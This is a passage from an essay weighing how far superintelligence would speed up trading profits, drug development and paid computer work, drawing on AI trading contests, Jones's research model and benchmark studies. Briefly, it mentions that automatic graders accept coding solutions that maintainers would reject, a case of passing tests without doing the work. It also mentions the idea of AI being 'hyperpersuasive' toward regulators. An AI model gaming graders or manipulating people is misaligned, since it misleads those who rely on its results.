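
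A superintelligence might see many pricing mistakes that Renaissance misses. If it found ten times as many of the same size, it could invest about $100 billion at Medallion's rate of return. Medallion's record doesn't show whether that many exist, but it does suggest that the limit is the number of mistakes a trader can find, multiplied by the money each can absorb.

### AI systems that trade

Several groups have let AI models trade on their own. The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest with real money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes its first two seasons. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) covers a currency-trading contest. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two platforms, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP, where users set up their own AI traders. Wang (2026),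 in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed past markets to run the same test many times.

| Experiment | Traders and money | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6 models with $10,000 each in cryptocurrency futures | 17 days, October to November 2025 | None | Two gained 22% and 5%; four lost 31% to 63% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 8 models in four contests, $10,000 per contest, in tokens that track American technology shares | About two weeks, November to December 2025 | None | 6 of 32 accounts made money; together they lost about a third |
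| DX Terminal Pro | 3,505 accounts with users' own money, in memecoins | 21 days, February to March 2026 | None | 16% made money; the median account lost about half |
| HKU Business School | 10 models with $100,000 each, mainly in currencies | Six weeks from April 2026 | None | From a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss |
| DXAP | 500 to 599 AI traders, mostly with simulated money, in futures | June to August 2026 | Human amateurs on the same exchange | 41% of trades made money, against 50% for the humans |
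| Wang | 6 models with $100,000 of simulated money, in 56 large American shares | January to November 2026, plus 2020 and 2022 | A fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index | In 2026 the models averaged −0.6% to 8.1%; the fund gained 12.1% |

The heavy losses are better evidence of faults in today's AI traders than of the limits of markets. If prices were perfect, a trader who picked at random would lose only the trading costs on average. On DXAP, costs explain less than a third of the losses, which were $217,000 with fees and would have been $148,000 without them. The AI traders on DXAP typically bet five times the money they put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. Alpha Arena's models often traded too much. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades, then made 1,418 trades in a single contest of the next season, in which the best performer made 158 (later figures from ThinkAdvisor,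 2026). Better software could probably correct these faults without finding any mistakes in prices.

Wang's test is more informative because it separates stock-picking from exposure to the market. A fund that holds shares while all shares are rising makes money without skill. The test therefore measures alpha, the return left after subtracting what the same exposure to the market and to broad types of share would have earned. Chance could explain the alpha in all 91 runs, and the average was −2.3 percent a year. A simple rule that buys shares whose prices are already rising gained 19 percent in 2026, more than any of the models.

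News did not help the models either. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good headlines about earnings and bet against them after bad ones. The rule seemed to earn 0.32 percent per trade when each trade used the closing price from the day of the headline, even if the headline appeared after the close. When trades had to wait until the market next opened, the rule lost 0.07 percent per trade. The headlines were informative, but the price had moved before anyone following the rule could trade. Grossman and Stiglitz would predict this result for information that costs almost nothing.

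A model can also do well on tests of past markets by remembering what happened. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a model could predict how a company's shares would move around an earnings announcement, given only the ticker symbol and the dates. The model was right 59.2 percent of the time for announcements before its training data ended, and 53.3 percent for later ones.

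### Skill and luck

Contests that last a few weeks are far too short to detect modest skill. In Wang's test, one run's alpha over about a year had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so luck often moved it by that much. With that much luck, a trader whose skill was worth 3 percent a year would need about 23 years to show it with the usual statistical confidence. Over 17 days, that skill would add 0.14 percentage points, while luck would typically move the result of a portfolio as cautious as Wang's by about 1.6 points. Luck would have moved Alpha Arena's results more, because its models made much riskier bets.

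Midway through the first season of Nof1's trading competition, two models had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders who bet at random with similar leverage, and about 10 percent of them did as well as the best model. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do as well is 47 percent. The two models then lost most of their gains. Nof1 had warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck.

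The same caution applies to favourable results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported that AI traders often beat buying and holding, but one system's return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.7 to 21.9 percent depending on which model it used. An edge as large as Medallion's would be much easier to detect, and Wang's runs of about a year would probably have revealed one.

More capable models have not clearly traded better. HKU Business School found that the best models at reasoning or coding were not necessarily the best traders. Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 situations recorded on DXAP and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. These results are weak evidence about superintelligence, because only large differences would show up, and Wang tested nothing above mid-size commercial models.

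Public contests also leave out the people most likely to succeed. Jim Moran, whose blog Flat Circle tracks 11 such contests, found that the median model made money in only two. But he told Bloomberg, in the article that ThinkAdvisor reprinted, that the same AI traders should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk expects that when such systems start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Bridgewater's AIA Labs fund, which relies mainly on machine learning, does report results. It holds more than $5 billion and gained 11 percent in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), a respectable return but far below Medallion's.

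### What a large lead would be worth

A trader far more intelligent than all its rivals could make a lot of money before they caught up. How long its advantage lasts depends partly on how differently it thinks. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models a profitable signal as fading at a natural rate, plus an extra rate that rises with the number of AI traders and the similarity of their signals. If a signal naturally fades at 10 percent a year, its profit halves in about seven years. If crowding adds another 60 percentage points, the profit halves in about one year. The extra rate is zero when the traders' signals are unrelated, so a superintelligence with original ideas might keep its lead for a long time.

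However, copies of one AI are likely to have the same ideas. Every trader on DX Terminal Pro used the same Qwen model, and on March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within an hour. If a company sold its best trading AI to thousands of customers, they would therefore compete for the same trades. The company might earn more by keeping the AI to itself, as Renaissance does with its methods.

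Even a trader who keeps an advantage secret can make only a limited profit from it. Every purchase moves the price, which reveals a little of what the buyer knows, and people who keep losing to a better-informed trader can stop trading. The amount that other people are willing to trade at mistaken prices also limits the profit.

Trading profits don't include the benefit to everyone else. In the earlier example, nine researchers push the price up by 90 cents, so someone who has to sell 1,000 shares gets $900 more than if nobody had noticed the mistake. More accurate prices can also help promising companies raise money and discourage investment in bad ones. These benefits depend on whether the price is corrected in time to change a decision. Correcting it one second sooner rarely changes one, but finding out a year sooner that a company's product doesn't work could stop investors from paying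 for another factory.

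## Drug development

Drug companies spend much of their money testing drugs that turn out not to work. A new drug has to pass three phases of trials in people before a regulator will consider it, and most drugs fail one of them. AI has become very good at designing drugs, but testing them still requires patients and time.

### Amodei's forecast

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and running in millions of copies. He expected it to eliminate most cancer, cure most genetic disease and double the human lifespan to 150.

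The forecast sounds like the scalar view, but Amodei also writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He proposes that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists think about the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit intelligence in the same way:

1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
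2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
4. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do, including how they test drugs.
5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits eventually. For example, an AI might invent a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals.

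His estimate of the speed depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, is one example. He believes AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a small number of researchers make most of them, many could have come years earlier, and many began as neglected projects. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

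These reasons are only suggestive. Some researchers may make several discoveries because an early success brought them money and staff, as happened to those who got lucky early in Denrell and Liu's simulation of careers. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, but nobody keeps a list of the other bacterial oddities that turned out to have no use. Still, an AI that had read all of biology might well have noticed CRISPR's potential sooner.

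Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments must follow others. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, because many experiments can run at once. If every drug takes seven years to test, the first result can't arrive sooner, but a thousand trials can run during those seven years if there are enough patients, doctors and money for all of them.

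### Why cures don't simply follow

Amodei writes that almost everything else in medicine follows from the major discoveries. Teslo (2026) disagrees in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, arguing that clinical trials, regulation and manufacturing stand in the way.

The most direct evidence is "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. The scientists know how to treat the next child, but they can't easily do so because manufacturing is too expensive, partly due to regulatory requirements. The discovery that Amodei uses as his main example had already led to a cure for one patient, but not to a cure for many.

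Teslo also cites Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades even as scientific tools became far more powerful. If better science were enough to make drug development more productive, the number should have risen.

Eroom's law is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of drugs approved per dollar of research spending might have fallen even faster without better tools, and a count of approvals gives a cure and a slight improvement equal weight. The decline has also eased in the last decade. Teslo attributes this partly to genetics, which has helped companies predict which drugs will work, and partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier. The first cause supports Amodei's view and the second supports Teslo's.

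A fall in drug approvals does not mean that scientists are running out of ideas. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research on more than four decades of American business data, in which Teresa Fort and four co-authors found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas for each research dollar. A drug company could likewise have more promising molecules than ever and still bring few drugs to market.

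Teslo estimates that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. Suppose the work before trials takes another five years. If AI made that work instantaneous, the process would fall from twelve years to seven, so each drug would arrive only 1.7 times as fast.

### A model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question about marginal returns into a calculation. Benjamin F. Jones is an economist at Northwestern University, and his model treats research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to some outcome Z, such as how long people with heart disease live. The rate of progress is

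dZ/dt = ζ · Z^φ · (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is how much gets done on task j, the integral runs over all the tasks, and ζ is a constant. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder, so a burst of AI progress speeds up research less in the long run than at first. θ describes how badly a neglected task holds back the rest. It works like the exponent r in the averaging formula from the first section, so θ = −1 gives a harmonic mean.

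People can do every task in the model, and machines can do some of them. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A research team has a fixed budget, pays fixed prices for labour and machines, and divides its money between the two to make progress as fast as possible.

Suppose machines account for one third of spending, roughly the non-labour share of research spending in rich countries, and θ is −1, Jones's central value. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be only (2/3)^−2 = 2.25 times as fast.

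The figure of 2.25 is the product of two 1.5-fold gains. When θ is −1, each task adds a delay, and if a team spends its money well, each task's share of the delay equals its share of the spending. Infinitely productive machines remove a third of the delay, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. They also free a third of the budget, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work.

Even this overstates what AI can do, because AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a laboratory building. If AI does only half the machine tasks, infinite intelligence removes one sixth of the delay and frees one sixth of the budget. Progress is then (6/5)², or 1.44, times as fast.

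The gains become much larger when AI takes over tasks that people do now. Let m be the machines' share of spending and ρ the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With infinitely productive machines, progress speeds up by

[ρ(1 − m)]^((1 − θ)/θ)

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the limit is 4 times. If it takes over 90 percent, the limit is 225 times. The table compares these limits with the gains from machines that are only ten times as productive as today's, assuming that machines start with half of all tasks.

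| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | No limit |

The automation share, or the fraction of tasks that machines perform, matters more than how productive the machines are. If AI takes over no human tasks, raising its productivity from tenfold to infinite increases the gain only from 1.7 to 2.25. If AI is only ten times as productive but takes over 90 percent of human tasks, the gain is 14. More productive machines speed up only the tasks they perform, and the remaining tasks take as long as before.

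Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. In this model, that requires AI to take over at least 53 percent of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. Amodei expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including running experiments through laboratory robots or by giving people instructions. But a technician who follows an AI's instructions is still doing a human task. The forecast therefore depends on robots and replacements for human trials as well as ideas.

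### Two assumptions behind the numbers

Jones holds wages and other prices fixed because research is only about 3 percent of the economy, too little to change what most workers earn. This reasoning is less convincing for specialists' wages. In the 225-fold case, people keep only a tenth of their former tasks, and the team spends its whole budget on those tasks, 15 times as much as before. Jones assumes that this buys 15 times as much work.

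In drug development, the remaining tasks might include finding suitable patients, treating them and watching for side effects. Nobody could suddenly get 15 times as many experienced trial doctors at today's pay, let alone 15 times as many patients with a rare cancer. If the extra money bought no extra work, the limit would be 15 times instead of 225. The limit would be 2 instead of 4 if AI took over a quarter of human tasks, and 1.5 instead of 2.25 if it took over none. Under the same assumption about money, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 85 percent of human tasks. The true figures probably lie between these and Jones's, since higher pay would attract some people to train as specialists.

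By contrast, assuming a fixed budget could make the model underestimate the progress AI would bring. Progress in the model rises in proportion to spending, and companies and governments could spend more if AI made research more rewarding.

The value of θ is less certain than the prices. Jones takes it from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. But they estimated it from differences between people, so it measures how far a strong scientist can make up for a weak colleague. It may be a poor guide to how far an AI can make up for a slow trial.

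Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. This shows that other tasks hold economics back, but it is little evidence about the value of θ. Suppose that such calculations once took up 1 percent of spending and then became a million times as productive. Progress would speed up by about 2 percent if θ were −1 and by about 15 percent if θ were 0, a difference nobody could detect in the history of economics.

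The uncertainty about θ matters more when AI can do more tasks. If AI takes over no human tasks, infinitely productive machines speed up progress by 1.8 times when θ is −2 and by 3.4 times when θ is −1/2, so Jones's conclusion that brilliance at a few tasks achieves little is fairly safe. If AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks, the same two values give 58 and 3,375 times, so his figure of 225 only illustrates how fast the limit can rise.

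### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good test of how much excelling at one task is worth. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Amodei treats it as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human work. Jones says it made an enormous gain at an important task but has not, by itself, done much to speed up drug development.

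A team designing a cancer drug has to find a mutation that drives the disease, work out the shape and function of the protein involved, and find a compound that disrupts the process without serious side effects. It then has to test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold mainly helps with the protein's shape, which is only part of what the team needs to know. For example, cells attach phosphate groups to proteins after making them, and these can change what the proteins do. In Jones's model, if working out protein shapes accounted for 5 percent of the spending on a new drug, making that work free would speed up progress by about 11 percent.

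Isomorphic Labs, the company that grew out of AlphaFold, has moved more slowly than it hoped. In July 2025, Fortune reported that the company was getting ready to test its drugs in people (Nolan, 2025). Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that trials would begin by the end of that year. In January 2026 he changed the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). The company still raised another $2.1 billion, which it announced in May (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

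The delay is only weak evidence against AlphaFold's value. The main paper on it appeared in 2021, and a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Even if AlphaFold had greatly improved the choice of drugs, few of those drugs would have reached patients by now.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1.

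*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the best-known analysis of how these drugs perform, found that 80 to 90 percent succeeded in Phase 1. Santoro (2026), in ProMarket, describes it as a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen drugs and gives the later results and the average cost of each study. The table compares these figures with the FDA's for all drugs.

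| Phase | What it tests | All drugs that move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeed | Average cost of a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | About 70% | 80% to 90% | $4 million |
| 2 | Whether the drug seems to work | About 33% | About 40% | $13 million |
| 3 | Whether it works better than the alternative | 25% to 30% | Too few results | $20 million, often far more |

Santoro concludes that AI has learned to design good molecules but not to choose the right biological target, the protein or process that a drug should act on. Chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data, so a model can learn which molecules will be stable and tolerable. Scientists understand much less about which proteins cause a disease, and even a well-designed drug fails in Phase 2 trials if it blocks the wrong one.

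This explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. If ten of the AI drugs had finished Phase 2 and four had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 70 percent. The advantage in Phase 1 also depends on what the usual success rate is. Santoro puts it at about half, and reports that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market. If the usual rate is 70 percent, as the FDA has it, raising it to 85 percent would improve the overall chance by only a fifth. Some companies may also have chosen well-understood targets, which would make their drugs safer whether or not AI designed them.

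The FDA's figures show where better thinking would help most. They imply that about 6 percent of drugs that start trials pass all three phases. That share would rise to 9 percent if every drug passed Phase 1, or to 19 percent if every drug instead passed Phase 2.

Santoro calls the early work the cheap part, and contrasts it with the roughly $2.6 billion needed to bring one drug to market. But his average costs and the FDA's success rates imply only about $280 million of trial spending for each success, even counting the failed drugs. The rest must come from costs such as repeated or unusually large trials, research before trials, and the return that investors expect while they wait. Investors who want 10 percent a year need $2.59 back for each dollar spent ten years before approval.

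Saving time early in drug development is worth more than the money it saves on the early work, because sales can also begin sooner. Insilico Medicine reports that it went from choosing a target to having a drug candidate in about 18 months, for $2.6 million. This traditionally takes four to six years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, sales that begin three years sooner are worth a third more.

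### The three drugs furthest along

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on placebo (*Late-Breaking Data*, Dermatology Times, 2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, pharmaphorum, 2026).

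Whether this counts as an AI drug is debatable. BioSpace calls the drug "designed with AI", but its inventor, Nimbus Therapeutics, used physics simulations as well as machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research says he would not call it the first AI drug. The drug's target, a protein called TYK2, was already known.

Zasocitinib is a good counterexample to the idea that designing the molecule matters less than choosing the target. Bristol Myers Squibb already sells a pill, Sotyktu, that blocks the same protein. When Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, compared the two directly, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu.

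Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, tests whether AI can choose a drug's target as well as design the molecule. AI did both, and one of the lead investigators says nobody had linked the target protein to such scarring before. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The result is encouraging but comes from few patients. A larger trial in China, with about 320 patients treated for a year, began in September 2026, and results are expected in October 2029.

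Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an asthma antibody, which it is now testing in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The trials began around January 2026 and should produce their main results in late 2028 or early 2029. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in AI drug discovery, however, abandoned its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs that it worked did not last.

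### Could better drugs have shorter trials?

Amodei makes a good argument that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, because a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months.

The statistics support him. Suppose that a fraction p of patients improve on a drug and a fraction q on placebo. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, each group needs about

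10.5 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

patients. If the drug raises the share who improve from 12 to 17 percent, each group needs about 1,000 people. If it raises the share from 12 to 70 percent, as zasocitinib roughly did, the formula gives about ten.

Yet Takeda had results from nearly 3,000 patients when it applied for approval. A drug that obviously works may still harm a few people, and only testing it on many patients will reveal this. A company needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, however well the drug works. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this very effective drug will have taken about seven years to reach the FDA's decision.

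Some benefits also take time to appear. Amodei's hardest case is ageing, where he admits that people might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it. He hopes for a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that would quickly show whether a drug slows ageing. AI could search existing health records for one. But a biomarker that predicts lifespan in untreated people may not predict it in people taking a new drug, and checking this requires waiting.

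The Covid vaccines are a favourable case for similar reasons. The virus was spreading so quickly that trials soon had enough infections to compare the groups. The vaccines' rapid development still shows that much of the usual seven years is not biologically necessary. Amodei thinks the vaccines could have been approved in about two months and that a typical very good drug might need about a year from start to finish. A year may be realistic for a drug that treats an infection or a skin disease, but not for one whose benefits or harms take five years to emerge.

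### Choosing targets and changing rules

Better targets would help more than shorter trials, because they would prevent failures rather than reveal them sooner. Rentosertib suggests that AI can find targets people have missed, and recent gains from genetics show that better knowledge can improve the odds. Amodei also expects AI to build cell models or simulations that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people.

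Teslo replies that trials produce the human data that such models would have to learn from. If so, trials and intelligence are complements. A cleverer AI would learn more from each trial, but companies would still have to run enough of them. Making trials cheaper would then help AI as well as patients, and the best use of a very capable AI might be to choose which trials to run first.

The remaining possibility is that AI persuades people to change the rules. At a dinner, an employee of an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", since it already outperforms professional debaters on some tests. Teslo was unconvinced and compared medicine to housing, which has become more expensive even though people have known for decades how to build it better.

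A regulator convinced by an argument for faster approvals may still need legislation to act on it, and voters who benefit from faster approvals may never know it, while those harmed by a bad drug will. But these rules can change. Chinese companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that large Western drug companies sign, up from none a decade ago, which Teslo treats as evidence that faster trials can achieve a great deal. An AI company also doesn't need to persuade the FDA to get early results, because it can test its drugs in another country, as Insilico is doing. People made those changes without superintelligence, so they show that rules can change but not that intelligence changes them.

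### What a new drug is worth

A successful drug can be extremely valuable to its inventor. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib, and some analysts expect annual sales to reach $5 billion if regulators also approve it for other diseases. Bristol Myers Squibb had expected at least $1 billion a year from a rival drug, Sotyktu, but sales in 2025 were only $291 million.

The size of the market can matter more than the quality of the science. Adaptimmune brought to market two rare-cancer therapies that Teslo calls transformative, but it is still struggling to survive because of their development costs. Competition also lowers the value of whatever AI makes easy. By 2022, about 150 companies were using AI to design small molecules, and Santoro expects most of the remaining profit to go to whoever can predict which drugs will work in patients.

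A cure is worth more to patients when medicine can also cure the other diseases that might kill them. Jones points out that the body relies on many organs and the failure of any one can be fatal, so someone saved from cancer may soon die of heart disease. Suppose three diseases each carry a 3 percent risk of death every year and nothing else is fatal. A person can then expect to live about 11 more years. Curing one disease adds about 6 years, and curing another adds about 17 more. Real risks rise with age, which makes the gains smaller, but the pattern favours Amodei's vision of many cures at once.

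## Paid computer work and running a business

Work on a computer avoids most of the delays that slow drug development, because a client can open the finished file and judge it the same day. It also provides the best evidence for the view that intelligence is a single quantity that brings economic success. AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. The share of freelance projects that the best model completes to a professional standard has also risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year.

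### Is AI capability one number?

Researchers look for a general factor in AI much as psychologists look for one in people. They treat benchmarks, or standard tests, as the questions and AI models as the people answering them. They put all the scores on a common scale and calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Then they find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of r, this one dimension accounts for a share of

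(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The share would be one twelfth with 12 unrelated benchmarks and 100 percent with 12 perfectly correlated ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models that had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81 percent. The actual share was 79 percent.

Other analyses also find one dominant dimension. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used only five benchmarks, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who studied a much larger group of models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used the widest range of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

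| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |

Krakauer puts the usual share for human tests at 40 to 60 percent, so by this measure AI models differ along a single dimension at least as much as people do. Epoch AI's share is probably lower than the others because its tests range from advanced mathematics to understanding video.

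Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values of all three that best fit the whole collection of scores. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

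Even if capability is one number, the formula implies that the same gain can raise scores by very different amounts on different tests. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 in capability should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML but from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

Brock's objection that intelligence has no natural unit applies to the index. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers. Epoch AI says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

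### Why the scores rise together

AI scores on different benchmarks could be correlated because newer models have more computing power, more data and better training of every kind, just as children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this drop is very uncertain, but a large general factor probably remains even among models of the same age.

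Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and companies do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep one would support the view that intelligence is a single quantity.

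A small piece of evidence favours the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest dimension in Epoch AI's data distinguished models that were good at working through computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised the pattern as Claude's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found that the pattern persisted but that the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in the latest models. By November, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The improvement could have come from rising general ability or from more training on mathematics.

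Krakauer suggests that the general factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. But the later group contained only four models, and random scores for that many would give a share of around 60 percent on average, so the drop is hardly evidence that the factor is breaking up.

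Zhu's set of twelve benchmarks includes four that test paid work, such as GDPval, which covers professional tasks. For each of the four, Zhu predicted models' scores from their average on the other eleven, and this accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Using three dimensions instead of one raised the figure to 81 percent, although the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. The other eleven always included three tests of paid work, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict these scores.

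The general factor is therefore real, and an investor could learn a good deal from it, but it can mislead in particular cases. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall but was bad at software engineering.

### Would automated AI research produce general ability?

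The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters for recursive self-improvement. Many forecasters expect AI that can do AI research to become superhuman at nearly everything soon afterwards. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI improving itself inside a data centre would mostly get better at coding and at passing tests:

1. AI models become good at what they practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model.
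2. For most jobs, AI companies have text about the work but no record of people doing it. Coding is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training for other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.
3. A model that learns more from each example gains nothing where there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply the missing examples, because they would have to include what customers want, and nobody knows that until customers choose.

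Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will not arrive until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Reed notes that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular coding test.

The argument depends most on its first step, which is also the least certain. People who have never run a shop can learn to do it quickly because they bring skills from elsewhere, and an AI might do the same. Reed replies that even an AI designed to learn quickly on the job would have needed a varied set of real problems to develop that skill. The fourth step is convincing for products whose success depends on fashion or negotiation, but less convincing for a floor plan, which an AI can check against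 measurements.

Evidence since May is mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. This breadth would be strong evidence against Reed if Anthropic had trained the model only on coding and AI research. But Anthropic also advertises it for finance, 3D design and animation, so Anthropic probably trained it on those too, and customers have been using earlier versions for real work. Nobody has yet trained a model only on coding and AI research and then tested it on other work, which is the experiment Reed's argument is about.

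### From 6 freelance projects to 99

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced an index that tests whether AI can do work that someone has already paid a person to do. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to the news site The Decoder, the index has 240 projects, which came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total. The average price is $600, but half of the projects cost about $200 or less. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, puts the median working time at 11.5 hours.

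Each AI model gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes generous conditions in which a model now has up to 24 hours, a powerful chip when it needs one, and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out.

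The earliest scores in the table come from UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, the latest come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the rest come from the Center for AI Safety.

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
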